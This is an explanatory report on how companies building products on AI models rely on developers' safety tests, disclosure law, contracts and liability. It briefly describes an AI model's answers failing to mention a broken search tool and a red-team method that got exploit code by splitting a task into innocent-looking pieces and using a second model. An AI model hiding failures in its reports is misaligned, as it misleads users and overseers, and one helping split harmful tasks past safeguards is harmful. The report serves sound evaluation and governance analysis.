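# Relying on an AI developer's own safety tests: what integrators can know and what certification would have to show

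## What is an integrator relying on, and why can it not repeat the tests?

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that has learned from vast amounts of text and other data to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on request. A few companies train such models, and many more build products on them. Before releasing a model, the company that trained it tests it for danger. For example, it tests whether the model could help someone make a weapon, whether it misleads its users, and how hard it is to persuade it to ignore its restrictions. The company then publishes the results in a system card, a document that can be more than two hundred pages long.

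Firms further down the chain mostly take these results as given. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) observe in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* that adopters commonly base their decisions on reported results and run no tests of their own, partly because reading a report requires no computation.

### The parties and the product

The upstream developer (or just "developer") trains the model and tests it before release. A hosting provider runs the model on its own computers and answers requests sent over the internet. The developer and host are often, but not always, the same company. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Astra, a September 2026 model, through its own interface and through Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock. The integrator builds a product or service on a model it did not train. The end user works with the finished product and may not know whose model is inside.

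Integrators usually modify a model before passing it on. They add instructions, connect it to tools and documents, and sometimes train it further on their own examples. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) points out that such changes can raise risk unintentionally, because a legitimate gain in capability can also be used for harm. This report therefore distinguishes the model from the product, following Reuel and colleagues, who call the product a "system". A model is the component considered apart from any deployment, chiefly its weights, which are the numbers it acquired in training. A product is a model used in an application, with an interface, tools and instructions around it. A developer can test its model and its own products, but it cannot test a product that another company has yet to build.

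An integrator might be a small company that sells an AI laboratory assistant to university chemistry departments. It has a dozen employees, including two chemists but no AI safety specialists. Students ask the assistant how to run a reaction, what to wear and how to dispose of the waste. The assistant searches the literature, reads the department's own procedures and drafts a plan. Its language and reasoning come from a model that the company accesses over the internet through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. Chemistry is a fairly demanding case because much ordinary teaching is closely related to subjects that developers try to restrict.

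### Four kinds of pre-release test

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model can do something harmful. One example is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions, some with images, about practical problems in virus laboratories. Human experts averaged 0.221. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model and its twin, Claude Fable 5.1.

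Tests of harmful behaviour measure what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simple test in which testers give the model a task that would normally need a web search, but with the search tool broken. They then count how often the final answer fails to mention the problem. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention it about ten times as often as Astra.

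Red teaming, in which testers attack a model's safeguards, measures how well those safeguards hold. Trajectory Labs, a firm under contract to Anthropic, spent roughly 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to make Fable 5.1 reproduce attacks on software with publicly documented flaws. Fable 5.1 alone produced no working attack, but in four sessions the firm got one by splitting the task into innocent-looking pieces and having a second, weaker model supply the critical steps.

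Uplift trials test how much a model helps people complete a task. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave half of them access to AI models as well as the internet. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted tasks that together represent the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core sequence, against five of the 76 without it. The AI group got further through the intermediate steps, and a pooled analysis put its advantage on a typical task at about 1.4 times, but the range of uncertainty (0.74 to 2.62) includes no advantage. Safety reports are ultimately about what people can do with a model's help, and this trial measures that more directly than any question set, though its results are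 no guide to the models of late 2026.

### Results before and after safeguards

A safeguard is a measure that keeps a capable model from doing harm, such as training it to refuse or filtering its inputs and outputs. Testers can examine a model with its safeguards off, to see how much harm it could do if the protections failed or someone stole the weights, or with them on, to see what a user of the released product is likely to obtain.

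Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 show the difference, because they have identical weights but different filters. Fable is on general release with strict filters, while Mythos is available to vetted organisations with looser filters. In a test with safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 wrote a full working attack on a flawed version of the Firefox browser's code in 245 of 250 attempts. Fable's filters catch such requests, and on most interfaces an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, then answers instead. Anthropic therefore puts Fable's ability on these tasks close to that of Opus 4.8. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that the previous Mythos, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", while it released the filtered version to the public.

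Either a model's score on dangerous knowledge or its rate of compliance with dangerous requests can mislead on its own. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) observe in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that a model may look safe only because it knows too little to be dangerous. That doesn't show whether its safeguards would hold in a more capable successor. The researchers compared two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which both answered 70 to 75% of questions correctly on a public test of chemistry knowledge with possible dangerous uses. When they turned the questions into realistic dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%.

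OpenAI tested its model against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals, without the extra filters it uses in production. It notes that these tests measure only one layer of protection, so a reader has to check which layers were on for each figure.

### Why the company cannot repeat the tests

The chemistry company's first problem is access. To find out the worst a model can do, testers use a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse. Most participants in Anthropic's expert red teaming and related exercises used an earlier helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1, because refusals would have lowered the scores. Ordinary customers never get that version. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists helpful-only versions and the ability to switch filters off among the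 special forms of access that a developer may grant to outside evaluators. In the commercial product, guardrails hide the full extent of what the model can do, and limits on the number of requests can keep the sample too small for firm conclusions. Anthropic's vetting programme for the life sciences might conceivably admit the company, but it relaxes only certain filters and leaves the model's refusal training in place.

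Much of the test material is also secret, for good reasons. Full transcripts can contain details about particular pathogens or weak points in safeguards, as Charnock and colleagues note. Published questions also tend to leak into training data, and a model can then score well from memory. But the secrecy prevents outsiders from knowing what a score means. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, give the example of a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons in the May 2025 report for Claude Opus 4. The report included no sample questions, so readers could not know whether the set tested recall of facts or the ability to plan.

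Even a public test is hard to repeat without details of how it was run and scored. In its *Request for Comment on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's Draft Document* (2024), Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, lists what is needed: the data and how testers prepared it, the exact prompts, the model's settings, the code, and any second model that graded the answers. HAI also cited a May 2024 count in which only three of 14 major developers had tests for intentional harm that outsiders could reproduce. A year later, Reed and colleagues checked three of the more detailed reports, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, against *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard of 28 criteria. None of the three gave a sample question or a full account of elicitation, which is testers' effort to bring out the most a model can do.

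Such details can change the conclusion. OpenAI tested its o3 model on a version of the virology test with one right answer per question, and o3 tied with its predecessor, o1, at 59%. When the test's makers later required models to mark every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. In a smaller case from Anthropic's recent figures, Opus 5 led Mythos 5 by 0.59 to 0.56 on Anthropic's old version of the same test, but Mythos 5 led by 0.59 to 0.55 after an update. Anthropic considers these differences too small to matter, and it is probably right, but an integrator choosing between the two models on that score would have chosen differently after the update.

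Integrators who download a model's weights and run it themselves avoid some of the access problem but often get thinner documentation. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that the safety sections of model cards frequently offer general disclaimers without the test method, the failures observed or the conditions under which safety breaks down. Integrators also named poor documentation among their biggest challenges in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), an interview and survey study.

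Anthropic tests several snapshots (copies of the model from different points in training) and bases its final judgement partly on the trend across them, but the integrator sees only the last version. The integrator also does not see the test transcripts, which would show whether a low score reflects a real limit of the model or a poor test.

An integrator with paying customers can probably afford to repeat at least the automated tests, at a few thousand dollars per model. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one AI agent through eight public benchmarks at roughly $800 in fees. In *EarlyEval* (2026), a single pass over one set of software tasks cost more than $2,200 for the most expensive of three leading models, and changing the configuration means paying again. *The Price of Progress* (2025) calls such costs prohibitive for independent and academic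 testers.

Uplift trials require a lot of human labour. The trial by Hong and colleagues ran for 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped biosafety laboratory, or nearly 24,000 hours of participants' time at full attendance. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) had its participants work at computers but still needed 57 of them, ten of whom worked over two months. Anthropic itself may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier.

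Even a company with enough money and staff to repeat the tests could breach the developer's terms of use by doing so. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reviewed the policies of seven major developers and found that none fully protected outside testers. Companies' rules barred researchers from jailbreaking ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and those who did so risked a ban or even legal action. These findings date from February 2025, and individual terms may have loosened since. The threat is more serious for an integrator than for an academic, because the integrator's product stops working if the developer closes its account.

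Finally, the evidence arrives late. Before Astra's release, OpenAI promised details of its safety tests in the system card "at launch", so integrators received the model and the evidence together. Outside evaluators with special access get only somewhat more time. Charnock and colleagues report that two of them had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, although under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. A cautious integrator can delay its own product and test the model after the model's launch, but Fable 5.1 followed Fable 5 within three months, and an eight-week trial would take up most of that time.

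### What the company can test

An integrator can still test a fair amount with ordinary access. Bowen and colleagues had no special versions of the models they compared. They used public questions mild enough to pass the filters as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, and measured refusals directly. The chemistry company could do something similar, though it would be wise to clear any deliberately harmful requests with the developer first. It would also have to check for fallback, because if a filter redirects a flagged question to an older model, the company may not be scoring the model it is paying for.

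Some public tests of everyday safety are closer to the company's trade. *LABSHIELD* (2026) tests whether models recognise laboratory hazards, including easily missed ones such as transparent glassware, and plan safely around them. In *ChemMat-AgentSafetyBench*, Yao, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue that a chemistry assistant's safety depends on the whole assistant, including its tools and documents, and not just on whether the model refuses a bad question. That is a reason to test the assembled product, which only the company has. The company needs to know six things.

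| Safety fact | Can the company test it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| How far the model could help with a chemical weapon if its safeguards failed | No | Requires a helpful-only version, hazardous test material and weapons experts |
| How well the safeguards resist a skilled attacker | No | Requires specialist attackers and the developer's permission |
| Whether the version it receives is the version the developer tested | No | Only the developer and the host can see this |
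| Whether the assistant refuses dangerous requests and still answers ordinary chemistry questions | Largely | The company can write both sets of questions and use ordinary access |
| Whether its advice on everyday laboratory hazards is correct | Yes | Public tests exist, and the company's chemists can grade the answers |
| Whether it stays safe while reading documents and using tools | Partly | The company can test its own set-up, but not every way of tampering with it |

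### Three senses of reliance

Relying on a result means acting on it without having checked it. The company must either rely on someone else for the first three facts in the table or stay out of the market. It relies on three separate things, each of which can fail while the other two hold.

An integrator relies partly on the developer to report its findings honestly, including the unfavorable ones. Specialists sometimes depend on this too. Charnock and colleagues recount that OpenAI once assured METR, a non-profit that tests leading models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Disclosure laws give integrators some support here.

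The integrator also relies on the developer's competence, because a developer can report in good faith and still be wrong. OpenAI published its Astra card on 3 September 2026 and revised the scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, on 22 September because it had set up the earlier runs incorrectly. Anyone who used the original scores to choose Astra for a medical product before the correction relied on faulty figures. A test can also run as planned but measure the wrong thing. Anthropic intends to retire one of its biological tests because it increasingly doubts that a good score means the resulting designs would work in a laboratory.

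The last is relevance, meaning whether a true and well-measured result applies to the integrator's own product. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks with Astra and counted about half as many serious lapses as with the previous model, but cautioned that this does not directly measure safety outside the company. Anthropic's figures show the problem in a setting closer to the chemistry company's. Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 99.53% of harmful requests on claude.ai, Anthropic's own website, and to 94.67% through the bare API. The share of long conversations about suicide and self-harm that it handled appropriately fell from 94% on the website to 60% through the API. Both sets of figures leave out the extra filters that run in production. The difference comes from the system prompt, the standing instructions that Anthropic places before every conversation on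 its website and that API customers have to write for themselves.

Through the API, Fable 5.1 also did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's previous release, mostly on questions about illegal substances. The model tended to refuse the explicit request but then give related practical details, often while discouraging use. A chemistry student's question about a controlled compound could easily raise the same problem. Anthropic encourages API customers to add safeguards to the system prompt. The chemistry company will have to write those instructions and test the result itself, because Anthropic's 99.53% was measured on a different product.

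## What must developers tell integrators, and who answers if it is wrong?

Anthropic published figures for both the API and claude.ai, which is the only reason the chemistry company knows that Fable 5.1 handles harmful requests less well through the API. Probably no law required Anthropic to publish them. Disclosure rules in Europe and the United States mostly cover the facts needed to connect a model to other software and the developer's view of catastrophic risks. Much of what an integrator needs to know about its own product falls into neither category. If a published result turns out to be wrong, the integrator will probably bear most of the loss, because standard contracts offer it little compensation and other legal claims are available only in limited circumstances.

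### Two lists in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act entitles regulators and integrators to different information about a general-purpose model. Annex XI lists what a developer must document and provide on request to national regulators and the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for supervising such models. Annex XII lists what the developer must make available to integrators, whom the Act calls downstream providers.

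| Information | Annex XI: authorities, on request | Annex XII: integrators |
|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks and suitable kinds of product | Yes | Yes |
| Acceptable use policy, licence, release date and distribution | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture and number of parameters (weights) | Yes | Yes |
| Format of inputs and outputs | Yes | Yes, with maximum sizes |
| How to build the model into a product | Yes | Yes, with software versions and links to outside hardware and software |
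| Data used for training, testing and validation | Yes, including quantity, selection and checks for bias | Type, provenance and curation |
| Training method and main design choices | Yes | No |
| Computing power and energy used | Yes | No |
| Evaluation methods and results | Yes, for models with systemic risk | No |
| Red teaming and other adversarial testing | Yes, for models with systemic risk | No |
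| How the system's software components fit together | Yes, for models with systemic risk | No |

Annex XII does not require any test results. It mentions testing once, in requiring information on the data the developer used for training, testing and validation. A developer could therefore explain where its test questions came from and leave out how the model scored. Even the authorities' list includes scores only for models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable models.

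The main text of the Act goes further than either annex. *Article 53*, which the European Commission publishes in a version consolidated in July 2026, requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document the results of the model's evaluation for the authorities. The documentation for integrators must contain at least the information listed in Annex XII. It must also give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act.

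The Act does not specify how much detail "a good understanding" requires. An integrator could fairly argue that a company building a product for students can hardly understand the model's limitations without something like Anthropic's separate website and API figures for conversations about self-harm. A less forthcoming developer might reply that a sentence of warning is enough, or that such figures are trade secrets, which the same paragraph of the Act allows it to protect.

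Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with public weights and architecture, are exempt from both documentation duties unless the model has systemic risk. An integrator that downloads a smaller open model may therefore have no right to documentation under Article 53.

### What the Code of Practice adds

Developers can use the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with Article 53. The Code is voluntary, and signing it does not conclusively prove compliance. Its transparency chapter includes a form for documenting a model, with boxes that show who receives each item.

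The form has no field for test results, for integrators or anyone else. It also gives integrators less detail than the authorities on some items. The AI Office gets the exact number of parameters, for example, while integrators get a range such as 100 to 500 billion. Only the authorities receive the amount of computing power used in training and evidence of the model's authenticity, such as a secure hash (a digital fingerprint of the files). Integrators do receive a description of the kinds of product the model should or should not go into, with a recommended length of up to 300 words.

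Measure 1.2 is the more useful part for the chemistry company. Developers that sign the chapter must publish contact details for integrators and answer requests for further information, normally within 14 days. The information must be necessary for understanding the model's capabilities and limitations relevant to the integrator's product, or for complying with the Act. The company could ask how often the model gives practical details about controlled substances through the API, which filters were running when that was tested, and what failures the developer already knows about. A request for all the red-team transcripts would probably fail, because the company doesn't need them to build its product and trade secrets remain protected.

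The Code also has a chapter on safety and security, which the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* page describes as relevant only to the few developers of models with systemic risk. Developers that sign the chapter report their evaluations to the AI Office in detail, but publish a summary only to the extent needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. An integrator may therefore be building on a model whose full test results are available to the regulator but not to the public.

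These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, a law firm's copy of the Act's timetable, but the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until a year later. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act specifically lists misleading the Commission as a ground for a fine, but not misleading an integrator. The Commission would have to treat the latter as a breach of Article 53, and the integrator would receive none of the fine.

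### What US states require at release

The United States has no general federal disclosure law of this kind, but three states have passed similar laws. Only California's is in force so far. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to "frontier" models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer.

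The developer of such a model must publish a transparency report no later than the model's release. Most of the required contents are basic: the developer's website and a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, how much outside evaluators took part, and other steps taken under their published safety framework. They can put all this in a system card.

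SB 53 therefore gives integrators results, which Annex XII does not, but only in summary and only about catastrophic risk. The law defines that as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The chemistry company would learn whether the developer thinks its model could help with a chemical weapon, but would have no right to learn whether the model gives bad advice about mixing solvents, which is much more likely to hurt one of the company's users.

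A company may not be able to tell whether SB 53 covers the model it uses, because coverage depends on training compute. Developers often keep that figure private, and the European form reserves it for regulators.

Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. So an integrator should at least be able to see that, for example, a section on chemical weapons has a gap. The law does not require anyone to show the integrator the redacted text, even in confidence.

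New York and Illinois have largely followed California. New York's governor signed an amended RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that it closely tracks SB 53 in many respects. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a transparency report with the same basic contents as California's. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois passed its law in July 2026, and a system card can satisfy its reporting duty too, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains. That duty also begins on 1 January 2027, while the rules on safety frameworks and annual outside audits follow a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety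 Law* (2026).

### Penalties for false statements

SB 53 prohibits a frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own safety framework. Neither ban applies to a statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances. Davis Wright Tremaine describes a similar prohibition in New York.

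California's maximum civil penalty is $1 million, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) reports that the Illinois attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York's governor announced the same amounts when she signed the original act in December 2025. These sums are small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, but a public finding that it misled people about weapons risks might cost it more in lost business.

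The bans also don't cover many of the errors that matter to integrators. For example, OpenAI's faulty HealthBench scores for GPT-6 Astra concerned the quality of medical answers, not catastrophic risk, so SB 53 would not help an integrator that relied on them.

An integrator could not easily enforce these laws itself, either. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, notes that the New York and Illinois laws expressly rule out private lawsuits. California's SB 53 lets only the state attorney general seek civil penalties, but it does not expressly bar private suits. A customer might therefore try to sue under California's unfair competition law over a breach of SB 53. Even if a court allowed the claim, the unfair competition law generally offers private claimants only an injunction or their money back, not damages for wider losses.

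These limits follow from the laws' purpose. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, describes the law as a way to generate evidence for future policy by having companies disclose their practices and government bodies check the claims. Customers benefit from the published reports, but lawmakers did not design the reporting requirements for them.

### How much developers disclose in practice

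Some developers publish more than the law requires. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness, from how they obtained training data to how they monitor the use of their models. The average was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The 2025 index included new indicators and new companies, so greater secrecy does not explain the whole fall. It also covers much more than safety tests. Still, the companies were especially closed about training data, computing power and what happens after release, none of which an integrator can find out from the outside.

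Reuel and colleagues looked more directly at evaluations. They compared 186 reports that developers published with their models against 183 evaluations from after release, mostly by academics, non-profits and other outsiders. They focused on social impact, which includes bias, privacy, harmful content and environmental cost. Developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and it declined over time on bias and environmental impact. Outsiders covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly, but they could not supply facts that only the developer has, such as the source of the training data.

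The researchers also interviewed developers, who tended to give such disclosures low priority unless customers' adoption or legal compliance depended on them. That is mildly encouraging for integrators, because it suggests that large customers could get more disclosure by making it a condition of purchase. The chemistry company would probably have to hope that bigger customers ask for the same things.

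Developers disclose much less about Chinese models. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip and AI industries, reviewed 857 Chinese model releases and could match a published safety result to a specific model in only 31 cases, less than 4%. Only nine had one by launch. Some of the other developers may have tested their models without publishing anything, but that does little to help an integrator decide whether to use a model. Chinese open-weight models are cheap and easy to adapt, so some integrators will accept the lack of published results and do what testing they can themselves.

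### What the contract leaves to the integrator

If a developer's report is wrong, the integrator's first recourse is normally the contract. Suppose the chemistry company pays $40,000 a year for API access to a model it chose partly because the developer reported strong resistance to jailbreaks. Six months later, the developer finds that its test was faulty and puts stricter filters on the model. The model then refuses so many ordinary chemistry questions that universities start to cancel, and the company spends $150,000 on moving to another model and refunding customers.

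The company would recover little of its $150,000 loss under typical terms. In their 2025 standard business terms, Anthropic and OpenAI supplied the service largely "as is", excluded indirect losses such as lost profits, and limited their total liability to roughly what the customer had paid over the previous 12 months. Even with a valid claim, the company could recover at most $40,000, and the exclusion of indirect losses might remove much of that. Both developers also promised to defend business customers against some claims, mainly over copyright and other intellectual property.

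The same terms make the customer responsible for checking that outputs suit its purpose, with human review where appropriate. Open-weight developers include similar advice in their model cards. In its card for Llama 3, for example, Meta tells integrators to carry out safety testing tailored to their own application before they deploy it. This is sensible, because only the integrator has the finished product. It also helps in a dispute, because the developer can answer most complaints by saying that the customer should have tested.

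That answer is fair for facts a customer can test, such as whether the assistant gives correct advice on everyday hazards. It is much weaker for weapons capability or resistance to skilled attackers, which the customer cannot test. Under the standard terms, though, the result is the same for both.

A larger customer may be able to negotiate better terms. The most valuable would be a warranty that the system card is accurate for the version supplied, with a higher cap on liability if it isn't. Some software contracts already promise that a service will match its documentation, and the parties can state whether that includes the system card. An integrator that buys through a cloud provider also has to check who is making the promise, because its contract may be with the provider alone.

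### Supply agreements for high-risk products

For some products, the AI Act will require a written agreement between integrator and supplier. Under *Article 25*, as the EU amended it in July 2026, the provider of a high-risk AI system and the suppliers of its components must specify in writing the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The amendment explicitly added AI models to the list of components. The exemption for free and open-source components does not cover general-purpose models.

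The legal category "high-risk" covers certain uses in areas such as employment and education, as well as safety components of some regulated products. An assistant that only explains reactions and drafts laboratory plans is probably not high-risk. If the chemistry company added a feature that graded students' laboratory reports, the product would probably become high-risk, because the Act includes systems that evaluate learning outcomes. The company would then need evidence of accuracy and robustness, some of which only the model's developer could supply.

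Article 25 also covers anyone who turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one by changing its purpose. The original provider must then share known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing where relevant. An integrator would want much the same from any supplier, but the original provider can avoid the duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

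None of this applies yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act, postponed the start to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, including education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also made breaches of these two cooperation duties punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

An integrator that buys through a cloud host may find the agreement hard to obtain. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, points out that the integrator may have no contract with the developer, which may not know where its model ends up. He proposes that information follow the existing contracts, so the host would collect it from the developer and pass it on. That seems more practical than asking every integrator to track down every supplier. But Article 25 largely leaves open what a developer owes the host, so the integrator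 could end up with a claim against a host that never had the test results.

Schnurr would also limit what integrators can ask for. A supplier would have to answer only requests that are necessary for a specific legal duty, but integrators could legitimately ask for more the more the supplier's component affects the product's risk. An integrator could therefore ask a good deal about a general-purpose model at the centre of its product. The supplier could share performance figures and test methods under a confidentiality agreement, and a trusted third party could check more sensitive material.

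Schnurr would also let suppliers rule out high-risk use in their terms, unless they had accepted or encouraged such use. This proposal is more contestable because, although it would spare providers of small web services from duties they never expected, a leading developer could use the same exclusion to avoid helping thousands of integrators. The research programme behind the paper received support or input from Microsoft, which both hosts and supplies models, though Schnurr presents the views as his own.

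### Product liability in Europe

Contract terms between businesses do not bind a student injured by the product. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (EU 2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including software that runs in the cloud, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. The chemistry company would be the manufacturer of its assistant even though another company trained the model inside it.

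An injured student would have to prove the injury, the defect and the causal link between them. The student could sue the chemistry company and, if a defective model made the assistant defective, the developer too, as the maker of a component. Where both are liable, the student can claim the full amount from either, and neither can use its terms of use to exclude liability. But a component maker has a defence if the defect is due to the design of the finished product or to the instructions of that product's manufacturer. A developer would probably blame the chemistry company's system prompt, and this defence might be a good one, given how much the claude.ai prompt improved Fable 5.1's results.

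The directive does not compensate the integrator for its own losses. Only natural persons can claim under it. They can claim for death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for damage to certain property and data. It excludes damage to equipment used exclusively for professional purposes, so a student could claim for a burned hand but the university could not claim for a ruined spectrometer. The directive also would not cover the company's $150,000 in moving costs and refunds.

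If the integrator pays the student and the developer is also liable, the integrator can seek a contribution from the developer under national law. The directive prevents companies from using contracts to limit their liability to injured people, but that protection does not clearly extend to claims between companies. The developer would presumably argue that its liability cap of 12 months' fees applies, and the outcome would depend on the contract and the country.

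The directive's rules on evidence may matter as much as its rules on payment. If a claimant shows that their claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant refuses, the court must presume the product was defective unless the defendant rebuts that presumption. A student's lawsuit might therefore uncover test records that the developer never showed the integrator.

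Bad advice from a chatbot may not count as a defect. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the author had meant minutes. A reader suffered a toxic reaction, but the court ruled that inaccurate advice did not make a printed newspaper a defective product. The preamble to the new directive also states that information is not a product. A claimant would argue that an assistant that generates dangerous instructions is malfunctioning software. That seems the better view, but courts will have to decide.

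### Misrepresentation claims in the United States

An integrator that wants to recover its own losses from an American developer might sue for misrepresentation. The rules vary by state, but to prove fraud, the integrator generally has to show that the developer made a false statement of fact, knew it was false or did not care whether it was true, and intended others to rely on it. The integrator must also have justifiably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. If the developer just did not take reasonable care to get the statement right, the integrator may be able to sue for negligent misrepresentation, but courts restrict who can bring that claim.

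The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, generally limits liability for negligent misrepresentation to harm suffered by a person or limited group whom the speaker intends to guide, or knows that the recipient intends to guide. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), investors had relied on an auditor's favourable report about a computer company that later failed. California's Supreme Court similarly allowed negligent misrepresentation claims only from people the auditor had intended to influence, because it worried that one careless report could otherwise expose an auditor to enormous claims from strangers.

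A system card on a public website resembles the kind of report that worried the court. An integrator would reply that it is not a stranger to the developer, which sells it access to the model the card describes. Its position would be stronger if the developer had answered a specific question in writing, because the developer would then know who was relying on the answer and for what. An integrator in Europe could request such an answer under the Code of Practice, and one elsewhere can ask its sales contact before signing.

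The *Restatement* also has a wider rule that someone with a public duty to provide information can be liable to anyone in the class of people the duty is meant to benefit. An integrator might argue that SB 53 creates such a duty, but that would be difficult because the legislature had public safety in mind and left the civil penalties to the attorney general.

Even an integrator that is entitled to sue may struggle to prove that the developer made a false statement. System cards tend to express their most important conclusions as judgements, such as "we believe the risk is low", which are usually opinions rather than factual claims like "the model scored 59%". An accurate number can also come from a poor test, in which case the integrator would have to argue that leaving out the test's weaknesses made the number misleading.

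The developer holds most of the evidence. A plaintiff can demand internal records through discovery, but generally only after the court has allowed the case to proceed, and in federal court a fraud complaint must already describe the circumstances in detail. The integrator may therefore need information from a whistleblower, an outside evaluator or the developer's own correction before it can sue.

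The chemistry company would also have to show that the statement affected its choice of model. It should keep a dated record of which results it read, which model versions they covered and which alternatives it rejected. Without that record, the developer can say that the company chose the model for its price and would have bought it anyway. The developer will also cite the instruction in its terms that the company do its own testing. A court might find it reasonable for the company to rely on the developer for facts that no customer could check, but much less reasonable for a refusal rate that the company could have measured in an afternoon.

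If the company proved negligence, it could normally seek its out-of-pocket losses, including money it spent because it relied on the statement, but not the profits it would have made had the statement been true. In the example, those losses might include most of the $150,000, but the contract's cap would reduce the recovery to $40,000 or less. A fraud claim could exceed the cap, because California's Civil Code does not let companies contract out of responsibility for their own fraud. So the company could realistically recover the full amount only if it showed that the developer knew the report was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Honest mistakes in safety tests are probably more common, and to cover those the company would do better to negotiate a warranty before it signs.

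## How much does a developer's own report of a passed test prove?

An integrator that will probably bear its own losses needs to know how much a passed test should reassure it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, gives a rough answer. It requires estimates of how common serious defects were before the test and how often the test passes defective models and good ones. Nobody has measured these rates for real safety tests, so the numbers in the worked examples below are illustrative.

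### What a pass is worth

Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 new models (20%) have a serious defect, such as safeguards that a determined student could get around. Suppose also that a sound test passes 30% of the defective models and 95% of the good ones, so 60 defective models and 760 good ones pass. Of the 820 models that pass, 60, or about 7%, are defective.

Suppose instead that the testers' elicitation is weak and the developer reports selectively, so that 70% of defective models and 98% of good ones have a reported pass. That gives 140 defective models and 784 good ones, so the chance that a model with a reported pass is defective is 140 in 924, or about 15%. The reported pass lowers the original risk by about a quarter, compared with almost two thirds for the sound test.

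Let *d* be the chance of a defect before the test, *a* the rate at which defective models pass, and *b* the rate at which good models pass. The chance of a defect after a pass is *da* / (*da* + (1 − *d*)*b*). Good models nearly always pass, so how much a pass proves depends mainly on *a*. A reader of a system card sees the pass but not *a*, and has to guess *a* from what the developer discloses about its methods.

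When testing is weak, a reported failure loses much less of its value as evidence than a reported pass does. A model that fails has about a 78% chance of being defective under the first set of numbers and 79% under the second. Weak testing mostly lowers the number of models that fail, from 180 per 1,000 to 76.

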